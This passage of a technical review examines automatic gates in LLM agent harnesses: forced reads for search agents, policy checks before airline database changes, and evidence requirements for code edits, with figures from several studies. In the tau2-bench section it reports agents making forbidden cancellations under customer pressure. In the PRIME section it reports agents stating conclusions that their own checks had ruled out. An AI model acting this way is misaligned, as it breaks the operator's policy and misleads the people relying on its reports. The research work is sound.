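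They suggest that the agent benefits from committing to the read itself. They say their controls support this interpretation best, but that they have not conclusively isolated the mechanism. That caution is justified because the 3-point lead amounts to 15 questions, on one dataset with one model, and the uncertainty ranges for the two versions overlap heavily. The fabricated call also recovered most of the gate's gain in this smaller test, 5.2 of 8.2 points.

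The agents may also have seen different text. The harness always inserted the top search result, but an agent whose answer the gate rejected chose its own passage, and it picked the top result only about half the time. On the two datasets that label supporting passages, 94% of forced reads opened one. Some of the gate's advantage could come from letting the agent pick the passage, even if reading itself has no special value. A fairer control would insert the passage the agent chose under the gate.

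Supplied text can work very well in other experiments. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the molecule tool's report directly in the prompt, and all six models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. Accuracy ranged from 75% to 100% when the models had to call the tool themselves. This test was easier than combining facts from several passages because the report contained the answer outright, but choosing to call the tool gave the models no visible advantage.

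In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave agents harder research questions with a passage of text in the system message, the instructions at the start of the prompt, and then let them search as usual. A passage with the decisive evidence raised accuracy over a neutral one by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. The samples were small, with 25 and 26 questions, and the researchers had used the known answers to select the passages. When the harness only listed the decisive page first in the search results, both agents often didn't open it.

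If the relevant document is known in advance, the harness can put it in the prompt at the start. With a search agent it usually isn't known, and the advantage of the gate is that the agent can choose which passage to read.

### How often the agent skips reading

A gate of this kind can help only on runs in which the agent would otherwise have answered without reading. Its overall effect should therefore be roughly

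$$\text{overall gain} \approx s \times g$$

where *s* is the share of questions on which the agent skips reading and *g* is the gain in accuracy on those questions. For HotpotQA this gives 0.215 × 14.9, or 3.2 points. The results for 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are 5.2 and 9.2 points. All three are within 0.2 points of the gains that Roh and Han measured. A forced read was worth about as much on MuSiQue as on HotpotQA, and the overall gain was three times as large because the agent skipped reading about three times as often.

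Developers can count unread answers in ordinary logs without knowing which answers were correct. Roh and Han recommend using this count to decide when to turn the gate on. *g* is harder to predict because it depends on whether the agent opens the right source and can use it.

Li and Zhao's gate for scientific searches did not improve accuracy, and it shows how low *g* can be. Of the 1,720 look-ups that the harness forced, only 22 reached the correct paper. Without the gate, the agent already made 7.56 look-ups inside papers per question, so it was not generally avoiding inspection. The gate could also fire before another search, and when it did, the harness chose the highest-ranked paper the agent had not yet inspected. The agent had to find one paper in result lists of up to 200 entries, whereas Roh and Han's search tool returned five passages that usually included a useful one.

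Roh and Han also tried the gate on three sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of open models, in seven tests of 200 questions each. Again, the gate tended to help more where the agent more often gave wrong answers after inadequate reading. Only one gain was clearly larger than chance variation would explain, 6 points for the smallest model on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, the same model gave wrong answers after inadequate reading on 51% of the questions, yet the gate lowered its accuracy by 2 points. This count includes cases where the agent opened one passage that did not cover the question, which the gate does not prevent.

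A stricter gate could reject those answers too. Roh and Han tested several stricter gates on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. One rejected an answer if the passages the agent had read mentioned too few of the names in the question. With this gate, the agent got three more HotpotQA questions and one more 2WikiMultiHopQA question right than with READ-GATE, but these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The gate also rejected more than two answers per question.

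Such a gate would correct few answers from some newer agents. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 65 medical questions, each based on a recent systematic review that the agent could find by searching. Of 769 answers, only 16 came from agents that had found the review but not read it. Two of those 16 failed, so requiring the agents to read the review could have corrected at most two answers. The larger problem was that agents never found the review in 114 cases, and 29.8% of those answers failed.

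The design of the search tool may account for some of this. Gumus's main search tool returned summaries of the records without their abstracts, so the agent had to open a record to learn what a review had concluded. Snippets made of sentences chosen to match the question give an agent more reason to stop early. But snippets that reveal the answer explain only a minority of the mistakes in Roh and Han's data. They examined 980 wrong answers that agents had given without reading, and found the answer in the first 300 characters of a retrieved passage in 23.7% of cases. In 58.5%, they found no trace of it in the retrieved text, which suggests that the agent was guessing.

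### Medium effort and the step limit

At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini reads more reliably and the gate stops helping. Roh and Han tested this on 100 questions per dataset. With the gate, accuracy stayed at 95% on HotpotQA but fell from 90% to 83% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 74% to 70% on MuSiQue.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, as mentioned earlier, the agent lost eight right answers by running out of steps. It gained one, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The share of runs that reached the ten-step limit rose from 15% to 35%. The 4-point fall on MuSiQue could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

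Roh and Han conclude that forced reads used up the steps of an agent that was already competent. But it is unclear how the gate could have lengthened so many runs, because it acts only when an agent tries to answer without reading. At medium effort, the agent answered wrongly without reading anything on only about 22 of 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. The gate would also fire on correct answers given without reading, but Roh and Han do not report how often it fired in these runs. Some of the increase may be ordinary variation between runs.

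If the step limit is the cause, a developer could raise it or stop counting rejected answers as steps. Roh and Han do not report testing either change. Their result is a reason to check the step limit before adding a gate, but it does not show that reading a source made the agent's judgement worse.

Raising the reasoning effort helped far more than adding the gate. On the full sets of 1,000 questions, GPT-5-mini at medium effort without the gate scored 90.8%, 88.8% and 67.1%. At minimal effort, adding the gate closed 22% to 29% of the gap to those scores.

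### More thinking and less reading

An agent that reasons more does not always read more. Roh and Han ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, with the same search and read tools but without the gate. They compared runs with its hidden thinking turned off to runs that allowed it up to 1,024 thinking tokens before each response.

With thinking on, the share of answers the agent gave without reading a source rose from 52.3% to 58.0% on HotpotQA, from 40.8% to 65.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and by 42.6 percentage points on MuSiQue. The agent also got fewer questions right, with net losses of 44, 67 and 73 out of 1,000.

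One question listed symptoms such as fever, chills and possible liver damage, and asked for the genus of the virus that causes them. Without thinking, the agent searched, opened a passage about yellow fever and correctly answered Flavivirus. With thinking, it used its whole allowance of 1,024 tokens, searched once and answered without opening anything. Its answer repeated the symptoms and didn't name a genus.

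Skipped reading explains only some of the answers that became wrong with thinking on. In 41.9% of these cases on HotpotQA and 50.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent read a passage with thinking off but none with thinking on. In most of the others, it read the same number of passages but still answered wrongly. Some answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA also broke off mid-sentence because thinking had used up part of the output limit. The drop in accuracy therefore overstates the harm from skipped reading, although the agent did more often answer without reading when thinking was on.

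Other models have shown similar behaviour. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that Qwen3-8B called a tool in 84% of runs on molecule questions with thinking off and 12% with thinking on. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also reports that reasoning suppressed tool calls on hard tasks that needed them. The cause was different for two Llama models, which described their planned calls but never produced a valid one.

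GPT-5-mini changed in the opposite direction when Roh and Han raised its reasoning effort from minimal to medium. Its wrong answers after inadequate reading fell from 22.1% to 5.7% of questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and also fell on the other two datasets. A developer who changes a model's reasoning setting should therefore measure again how often it answers after inadequate reading, because the change could make a gate unnecessary or make it intervene much more often.

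## Automatic checks before an agent changes customer records

A customer service agent that cancels the wrong booking changes the database and may get no error message, whereas a search agent's wrong answer leaves the documents unchanged. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested automatic checks, called gates, against such wrong changes on the airline tasks of tau2-bench.

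*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates an airline with a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database and six that change it. Its prompt contains the airline's policy, but the tools enforce little of it. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel a reservation even if the policy forbids it. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, left the database in the wrong state without any tool error. In those cases, neither the agent nor the airline would have had a signal to try again.

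### A blocked cancellation

Each of their gates is a short function that runs before a tool changes the database:

$$g(\text{tool name}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

The function calls no model, changes nothing and has no access to the benchmark's answers. In task 48, a customer tries to get a forbidden cancellation by lying about the booking date:

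1. The customer claims to have booked that morning. The policy allows any cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but according to SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a software vendor's test, the record shows that the booking is 13 days old.
2. The agent believes the customer and calls the cancellation tool with the reservation number.
3. The harness holds the call and runs the gate, which looks up the booking time, fare, insurance and flight status in the database.
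4. The reservation doesn't qualify, so the harness returns a rejection with the reason and never runs the tool.
5. The agent can now refuse the customer's request or look for a permitted alternative.

In Reddy and colleagues' tests with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, agents with gates passed this task 16 times out of 16, while agents without them passed at most once in 16. Some stronger models don't need gates. In SASY's test, Claude Opus 4.5 passed all five attempts with only the policy in its prompt.

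Unlike the gate that makes a search agent open a passage, the cancellation gate checks the relevant facts itself, so it also stops an agent that opened the reservation and still believed the customer. But a developer has to know in advance which facts matter and write the rule for them.

The main experiment used the cancellation gate and three others. One covers baggage changes, one rejects any change to the number of passengers, and one rejects a change to any record the agent has not read in the current session. This last gate applies the read-before-write rule for files to database records. If a gate's own code crashes, the harness lets the call through.

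### Success with and without the gates

Reddy and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks five times with the gates and five times without. They then repeated the gpt-4o-mini experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task:

| Model | Runs per version | Success rate without gates | Success rate with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
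| gpt-4o-mini, replication | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The replication makes it very unlikely that the first result came from lucky seeds. It used three times as many runs, but its interval is no narrower because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks. The gpt-5.2 result has not been replicated, and its interval almost reaches zero.

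The gates also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent, raising the share of tasks it passed on all five attempts from 8.0% to 26.0%.

### How often a gate fires

As with the search agent that skips reading, the total gain should be roughly the share of cases in which a gate fires times the gain in those cases. To test this, Reddy and colleagues divided the tasks according to whether any gate fired in the gated runs. The last column multiplies each change by that group's share of the 50 tasks:

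| Model and group of tasks | Tasks | Without gates | With gates | Change in points | Contribution to total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, a gate fired | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 | +10.0 |
| gpt-4o-mini, no gate fired | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 | +2.4 |
| gpt-5.2, a gate fired | 18 | 33.3% | 66.7% | +33.3 | +12.0 |
| gpt-5.2, no gate fired | 32 | 76.9% | 74.4% | −2.5 | −1.6 |

Most of the gain came on tasks where the gates blocked a change, as expected if the gates caused it. The 5-point rise on gpt-4o-mini's other tasks could be chance. It could also be partly a selection effect, because the agent happened to attempt no blocked change on those tasks in the gated runs but may have attempted changes the gates would have blocked in the ungated runs.

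The same figures roughly indicate how well each model recovers from a rejection. Gates fired in 83 of gpt-4o-mini's 250 runs, and the agent gained 25 successes on the tasks concerned, or about three for every ten runs with a rejection. With gpt-5.2, gates fired in 43 runs and the agent gained 30 successes, or about seven for every ten. The stronger model triggered the gates about half as often but seems to have recovered from rejections much more often.

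Even a perfect gate adds little if the agent rarely attempts a forbidden change. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built their own gate for the same airline. In 24% of runs without the gate, Qwen3-235B made a change that the gate would have rejected. Adding the gate raised its success rate from 39% to 54%. Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model, made such a change in only 3.5% of runs, and its success rate rose from 73.0% to 75.5% with the gate, which could easily be chance. Its remaining mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payment methods or passenger details in otherwise permitted changes, which a rule about eligibility can't catch.

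The choice of tasks matters for the same reason. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised the success rate by 30.0 points on eight tasks selected for this kind of failure.

### Auditing each gate

To find out which gates were right, Reddy and colleagues compared every rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution also avoids the change, and as a false block if the reference solution makes it. The audit pooled several sets of runs and included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that was not in the main experiment. The last column gives the change in the success rate when they removed one gate and kept the other four:

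| Gate | Rejections | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share correct | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 |
| Read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage rules | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy rules | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 |
| Fixed number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the 12-point gain. The gate made 161 of the 257 correct blocks and no false ones, which supports their conclusion. Removing the gate reduced the gain by only 2 points, which supports it only weakly. The drop should have been far larger if the gate produced most of the gain, unless the other gates stopped many of the same cancellations.

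The changes in success after removing a gate are probably mostly noise. The passenger gate fired only nine times and was right every time, yet success rose by 4 points without it. The differences of 2 to 6 points are also small compared with the uncertainty in the main experiment, where the interval extends more than 8 points on either side of the estimate. A set of six gates scored 46.0% with gpt-4o-mini, 4 points more than the main set of four, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing almost any gate helps.

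So the 3-point rise without the reading rule isn't good evidence that the rule did harm. The rule's 90 rejections are more informative. In 70 of them, the agent was about to change a record it had not read, and the reference solution doesn't contain that change. But the rule allows the same change once the agent has read the record, whereas the cancellation gate rejects a forbidden cancellation every time the agent tries it.

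The 20 false blocks are less damaging than they look, because the agent could read the record and try again. A false block from the baggage gate is worse, because the rule itself is wrong and reading the record won't clear the block.

A reading rule covers every record, including in situations that no specific rule covers. But nothing in this experiment suggests that a reading rule can replace a check on the fact that decides whether the change is allowed.

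Reference solutions are an imperfect standard for this kind of audit. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for an earlier version of the airline tasks keeps only 26 of the original 50, partly because some answer keys required cancellations that the policy forbids. A gate would be right to block such a cancellation, but the audit would count it as a false block. Reddy and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using a corrected set of tasks. The order of actions can also matter. Zhang and colleagues describe a task in which the reference solution upgrades a basic economy ticket and then changes the flights. The agent tried to change the flights first, and the gate correctly refused, even though the reference solution contains the same change.

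### The block and the explanation

A rejection stops the change and also tells the agent why. Reddy and colleagues point out that the explanation alone might account for some of the gain, but they did not test this. Zhang and colleagues did, by giving Qwen3-235B the same rules in three ways, with 100 runs of each:

| Version | Success rate | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26 |
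| Relevant facts and rules added to tool results | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override by repeating the call | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

The three lower rows are too close to rank by success rate, so most of the improvement on these tasks may come from giving the agent the right information at the right moment. The gate's clear advantage is that it let no forbidden change through. Six of the eight forbidden changes made despite the warning were ineligible cancellations, typically after the simulated customer pressured the agent. In one run, the agent cancelled as a "goodwill gesture" because a colleague had supposedly promised it.

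### Loops, redundant gates and faulty rules

Some agents don't recover from a rejection. In task 39, the gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which failed all five runs. gpt-5.2 succeeded less often than before on three tasks where gates fired.

Gates are also redundant where the tools check the rules themselves. In tau2-bench's online shop, a forbidden change usually returns an error and leaves the order unchanged. Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on eight of the shop's tasks, and 37 of 64 runs succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 without the gates. The difference could be chance, but they also found that a bug in one gate made it block corrected requests the tool would have accepted. A company that controls its own tools can put the rules there and avoid maintaining them twice.

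Another weakness of the main experiment is that Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they used to write them. The replication changed the seeds but not the tasks, so it doesn't show how the gates would handle new requests. Reddy and colleagues also didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well as the gates.

Two other teams have since found gains using rules that a language model wrote from the policy, so the result is less likely to depend on one team's hand-written gates. However, both teams used the same 50 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues adjusted two of their rules after comparing them with the reference solutions.

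*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that generated rules can be unusable. For the shop, the model turned an instruction to authenticate customers before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication. A checking program removed such rules before the test. With the remaining airline rules, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That rise could be due to chance, but the improvement in passing a task two, three or four times in a row was statistically significant.

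The agent also made only 116 changes with the gate, compared with 353 without it. Most rejections were for acting without the customer's confirmation. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of that rule, in which each change needs its own "yes". If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the figure is 36.8%.

Checking a gate against hand-written rules can miss false blocks, as Yu and colleagues' audit shows. When they replayed the ungated runs, their hand-written reference rules matched all 228 of the gate's airline rejections. A separate review still found at least four false blocks, all of them attempts to change only the cabin class of a basic economy booking, which the policy allows. The comparison could not reveal these errors because the hand-written rules contained the same mistake.

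A correct rule can also fail because it gets incomplete evidence. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a gate that received only the first 800 characters of each tool result. In one case, the order's status came after the cutoff, and the gate rejected a legitimate change. In another, the gate's input no longer included earlier messages that showed the customer's identity, and the agent gave up on the change.

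### PRIME and missing evidence

A gate can make an agent too cautious if it blocks a conclusion without helping the agent find better support. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studied this with agents that check public records against a set of requirements. For example, a company might accept a software vulnerability report if the report has a description and either a severity rating with a curator-reviewed advisory or a link to a published advisory.

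Before the agent starts, PRIME defines which combinations of evidence are enough for each conclusion. The harness records the result of every check and rejects a conclusion unless at least one of its combinations is complete. If the curator's review is missing, the harness can point the agent to the advisory link, which might still justify acceptance. Xu and colleagues' gate for code edits gives similar guidance about missing evidence. Another version of PRIME runs the remaining checks itself if the agent stops early.

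Khosravi and Huo tested these parts on 480 tasks with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and allowed 20 tool requests per task. The score gives more credit for stronger conclusions, but only if the record supports them:

| Version | Unsupported conclusions | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the requirements and its own results, no gate | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Gate only | 0% | 30.1 |
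| Gate and guidance | 0% | 45.5 |
| Gate, guidance and automatic completion | 0% | 59.2 |

The highest score the records can support is 59.2. The agent scored 38.0 without the gate and 30.1 with the gate alone. With the gate alone, it often settled for a weaker conclusion when another check would have justified a stronger one. The loss of lucky guesses explains little of the drop, since only about 1.6% of the ungated agent's runs ended in a true conclusion without the required checks.

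Agents given more instructions or information drew unsupported conclusions more often. A basic agent did so in 13.0% of runs, and adding an instruction to verify raised that to 19.9%. The rate was 26.7% for the fully informed agent in the first row of the table, partly because it gave an answer much more often. In 67 runs, it reported a conclusion even though its own results had ruled out every way of justifying it.

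The gate had a perfect record on these tasks because they were scored against the gate's own requirements and exact checks supplied the evidence. Automatic completion has a similar advantage. When the harness knows where each piece of evidence is and has enough requests left, it can reach the strongest justified conclusion without the agent's help, so an ordinary script would work too.

An agent is more useful when the evidence has to be found first. Khosravi and Huo tested this by giving each requirement three possible locations for its evidence. With a tight limit on requests, PRIME without automatic completion scored 51.5, and a script that tried the locations in a fixed order scored 40.3. With twice as many requests, the script scored 58.5 and PRIME scored 48.8 because the agent stopped too soon.

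Guidance also helped some models more than others. It raised gpt-oss-20b's gated score from 26.9 to 58.5, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 24.7 to 26.1.

The gate lost its advantage when a model had to judge written evidence. On 240 such tasks, the agent with the gate and guidance reported unsupported conclusions in 4.6% of runs, compared with 4.2% for the agent without a gate. The harness had recorded wrong judgements as evidence, and the guidance led the agent to make more of them. Requiring a second, agreeing judgement reduced the rate to 0.8%, but it also lowered the average score from 57.5 to 55.1 and added 1.2 model calls per run.

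## Holding back code edits until task-specific evidence has been seen

ECLoop, a code-edit gate that Xu and colleagues built, postpones an edit or a submission until the trajectory contains the evidence that the task's conditions call for. A developer can write the rules for an airline's policy once because the policy applies to every customer, but the code an agent should inspect before fixing one bug may be irrelevant to the next. ECLoop therefore uses a new set of conditions for each task.

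Unlike a read-before-write rule, ECLoop can require the agent to look at files other than the one it is about to change, such as `checkout.py` in the shop example.

### From a bug report to a list of conditions

ECLoop handles a task in five steps:

1. A language model takes the bug report and the structure of the project and proposes what the agent should observe before each type of edit and before submitting.
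2. The harness ties these proposals to functions, callers and tests that exist in the project.
3. After each observation, the harness compares the trajectory with the conditions and updates its record of which ones the agent has met.
4. The harness shows the agent what evidence is still missing.
5. When the agent proposes an edit or a submission, the harness checks the conditions for that action. If any are unmet, it postpones the action and tells the agent what to look for. It does this up to three times for the same target, then lets the action through and records the unmet conditions.

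ECLoop decides only whether an action is ready. The agent still chooses what to inspect next and how to fix the bug.

The comparison in step 3 appears to be ordinary program code, because the only extra model call that Xu and colleagues mention in their cost figures is the one that writes the conditions. Their list of limitations makes this less clear, since it includes "gap assessment" among the things that the agent's own model produces. The difference affects reliability, because a program that searches the trajectory for a function's text gives the same answer every time, while a model asked whether the agent has seen enough may not.

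### The evidence gap for one action

Let $C_q$ be the set of conditions for task $q$, and let $E_t$ be the evidence in the trajectory at step $t$. The evidence gap for a proposed action $a_t$ can then be written as

$$U_t(a_t) = \{\,c \in C_q : c \text{ applies to } a_t \text{ and } E_t \text{ does not satisfy } c\,\}$$

The action may proceed when this set is empty. ECLoop also keeps a global gap, $U_t$, which contains every unmet condition across all actions. The agent sees the global gap as it works, while the gate uses the action-specific gap.

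For the bug in the online shop, ECLoop might produce three conditions. Suppose the agent has opened `prices.py` and now proposes to make `load_price` return zero:

| Condition | Applies to | Met when the agent proposes the edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the body of `load_price` in `prices.py` | Editing `load_price` | Yes |
| Read the code in `checkout.py` that calls `load_price` | Editing `load_price` | No |
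| Run the tests that cover `load_price` | Submitting | No |

The gap for the edit contains only the unread caller, so the harness postpones the edit and names `checkout.py`. Once the agent has opened the calling code, the gap for the edit is empty and the edit can go ahead. The global gap still contains the tests, but those would block only a submission.

The customer's bug report mentions a crash on the catalogue page but not the checkout. A model working from the report alone might never propose the second condition, so it has to come from the project's structure. If `checkout.py` called the function indirectly, for example by looking up its name in a settings file, a search for callers could miss `checkout.py` and the gate would allow the edit.

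### Results on 500 tasks

Xu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on all of SWE-bench Verified in both mini-swe-agent and Codex CLI. Each comparison kept the model, prompt, tools and harness the same and added only ECLoop. In each pair below, the first figure is for the plain agent:

| Harness and model | Success rate | Newly solved | Newly lost | Tokens per task, in thousands | Cost per task |
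|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% and 68.0% | 68 | 9 | 179 and 157 | $0.047 and $0.042 |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% and 80.6% | 33 | 9 | 219 and 206 | $0.073 and $0.069 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% and 50.8% | 68 | 16 | 111 and 105 | $0.030 and $0.029 |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% and 79.8% | 35 | 10 | 165 and 162 | $0.055 and $0.054 |

All four gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. The gains are smaller for MiniMax-M2.5, but even there, the McNemar test gives a probability of less than one in three thousand that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large in either harness.

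MiniMax-M2.5, the stronger model, had fewer failures to correct, so Xu and colleagues also report the net reduction in failures. ECLoop reduced GPT-5-mini's failures by 26.9% in mini-swe-agent and 17.4% in Codex CLI, and MiniMax-M2.5's by 19.8% in both. By this measure, the two models benefited about equally.

The choice of harness still mattered more than the gate for GPT-5-mini. The model solved 50.8% of the tasks with ECLoop in Codex CLI, fewer than it solved without ECLoop in mini-swe-agent.

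Xu and colleagues attribute the few lost tasks to the three-postponement limit. They say the agent kept proposing the same edit without gathering the evidence until the gate released it, and the patch was wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent solved those tasks without the gate. The postponements may have pushed the agent away from a fix it would otherwise have found, or the second run may have gone worse by chance.

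An agent sometimes fails when it repeats a task it has already solved. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) took 178 successful runs, restored each one to a point before the first edit to the project's code, and let the agent continue without advice. Ten of the 178 then failed. At that rate, GPT-5-mini would have lost about 16 of the 281 tasks it had solved in mini-swe-agent, but with ECLoop it lost nine. The comparison is loose because the models and harnesses differ, but it doesn't suggest that ECLoop does much damage to runs that were going well.

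### Fewer tokens despite the extra checks

Token use fell by 1.4% to 12.1% and cost by 1.5% to 10.2%, even though the gate makes the agent look at more code. These figures include the call that writes the conditions. Xu and colleagues attribute the saving to shorter runs. An agent that edits on a wrong assumption may take many steps to test and repair a bad patch, and the gate redirects it before that work begins.

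They also suggest that ECLoop saves more tokens where the plain agent fails more often. The four results don't fit that well. GPT-5-mini failed most often in Codex CLI, yet ECLoop saved only 5.4% of its tokens there, less than half the saving in mini-swe-agent. MiniMax-M2.5 had nearly the same success rate in both harnesses, but ECLoop saved 6.2% of its tokens in one and 1.4% in the other. The harness seems to affect the saving at least as much as the failure rate does, possibly because Codex CLI already used far fewer tokens per task.

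### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of ECLoop matter, Xu and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time on 100 randomly chosen tasks, using GPT-5-mini in mini-swe-agent:

| Version | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full ECLoop | 68 |
| No guidance about missing evidence | 63 |
| No updating of the record as the agent observes things | 59 |
| No blocking of edits and submissions | 58 |
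| Prose summary in place of structured conditions | 58 |

With the block removed, ECLoop's agent could still see what it had not inspected but was free to edit anyway, and it solved ten fewer tasks. In the airline experiment by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, a warning that the agent could override worked nearly as well as a gate. One possible reason is that the airline warning appeared when the agent attempted a forbidden change and contained the relevant facts, whereas ECLoop's guidance only names code that the agent still has to open.

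The version without updates comes close to testing whether delay alone helps. If the agent opens `checkout.py` and the harness doesn't record this, the gate keeps postponing the edit and telling the agent to look for evidence it has already seen, until the limit runs out. That version solved 59 tasks, so delay alone doesn't seem to produce the gain. However, the version may test more than delay, because an outdated list of missing evidence could also mislead the agent.

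Xu and colleagues take the prose summary's result as evidence that structured conditions work better than the same content in ordinary sentences. But a program can't easily match a paragraph of prose against a trajectory, so switching to prose may also have weakened the block on edits. If it did, the ten tasks lost with the prose summary may have the same cause as the ten lost by removing the block.

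With only 100 tasks, the smaller differences are uncertain. The full version solved five more tasks than the version without guidance, which would not be significant at the 5% level in a McNemar test even if it also solved every task that version solved. A ten-task difference is significant only if the reduced version solved at most five tasks that the full version missed. The ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a system) therefore gives better evidence for the block and the updates than for the guidance, but it does not show that the block matters more than the updates.

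### Reviewing the finished patch instead

Extra model calls can also be used to have the agent check its own work after it finishes. Xu and colleagues compared ECLoop with Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which the model reviews and revises its patch, here up to three times. With Self-Refine, success in mini-swe-agent fell from 56.2% to 54.8% for GPT-5-mini and from 75.8% to 74.0% for MiniMax-M2.5.

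The drops of 1.4 and 1.8 points are too small to confirm, as Xu and colleagues say they do, that a review after the fact "cannot recover from decisions made on insufficient evidence". Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on the same 500 tasks, ten times per setting. Although nothing changed between runs, the best and worst of each ten differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Vals AI, a company that tests models, recorded 74.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 in mini-swe-agent without a review step, almost the same as Xu and colleagues' result with Self-Refine.

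It is safer to say that self-review showed no sign of the gains that ECLoop produced. The task-by-task split of 33 to 9 makes the 4.8-point gain for MiniMax-M2.5 more convincing than the two success rates alone would, since 4.8 points is modest beside a 6-point range.

Self-review can also fail for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) made agents revise their repairs to 30 short programming exercises whether or not the current version worked. The share of correct programs fell from 82.0% after one revision to 67.3% after two, even though the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%, because the agents replaced some correct programs with incorrect ones. Self-Refine may lose some working patches in the same way.

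Self-Refine acts later than ECLoop, but it also has no list of code to inspect and can't block anything, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of timing. A closer test would let the agent finish, then give it ECLoop's unmet conditions and require it to satisfy them before submitting.

### Do agents really edit too early?

Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to preventing premature commitment. Their experiments measure success and cost, not how often the plain agent made an edit when its conditions were not met, so the evidence for this explanation is the ablation and the size of the gains.

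Coding agents generally work for a while before making their first edit. Patel and colleagues examined 500 runs of Qwen3-coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Verified. In the 476 runs that edited the project's own code, the median first edit came 60% of the way through the agent's actions, and 80.5% of first edits came after the halfway point. Before that edit, the agent spent much of its time reading files and running commands.

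An edit that comes late can still be premature in Xu and colleagues' sense, because an agent may read thirty files and miss the one that calls `load_price`. A gate with a specific condition would catch this, but a rule such as "spend longer investigating" would not.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* describes an experiment that supports this view. Researchers gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini varying portions of the code needed for a fix. The repair rate rose sharply only once more than half of the important places were visible, and leaving out relevant code did more harm than adding irrelevant code. The effect was much smaller on harder tasks, since more context helped little when the problem was beyond the model's ability.

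Other evidence suggests that many failures have a different cause. Patel and colleagues intercepted the agent's first edit and gave it a repair plan from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. The agent's success rate rose from 50.2% to 65.0%. The stronger model had no tools, so it based its plan on the bug report and what the weaker agent had already found. In the additional tasks it solved, the agent may have needed only a better interpretation of the evidence it already had.

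*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also studies coding agents that fail after reaching the right code. Fan and colleagues similarly found that stronger models more often went wrong when writing the patch than when looking for the file. ECLoop can help with such failures if the agent hasn't seen a relevant caller or test elsewhere in the project, but not if it has seen everything relevant and drawn the wrong conclusion.

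Researchers could easily measure the share of premature edits by running ECLoop on the plain agent's trajectories with the block and the guidance turned off, and recording which conditions were unmet at each edit. If premature commitment explains the gains, they should come mostly from tasks where the plain agent edited before meeting all the conditions, and results on the other tasks should change little. Reddy and colleagues similarly divided the airline tasks by whether a gate had fired.

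### Catching every edit

Such a measurement and the gate itself both depend on recognising edits when they happen. This is hard in mini-swe-agent because, according to SWE-bench, the harness gives the model only a command line. Every edit is therefore a shell command, and ECLoop has to distinguish commands that change source code from those that only read it or run tests.

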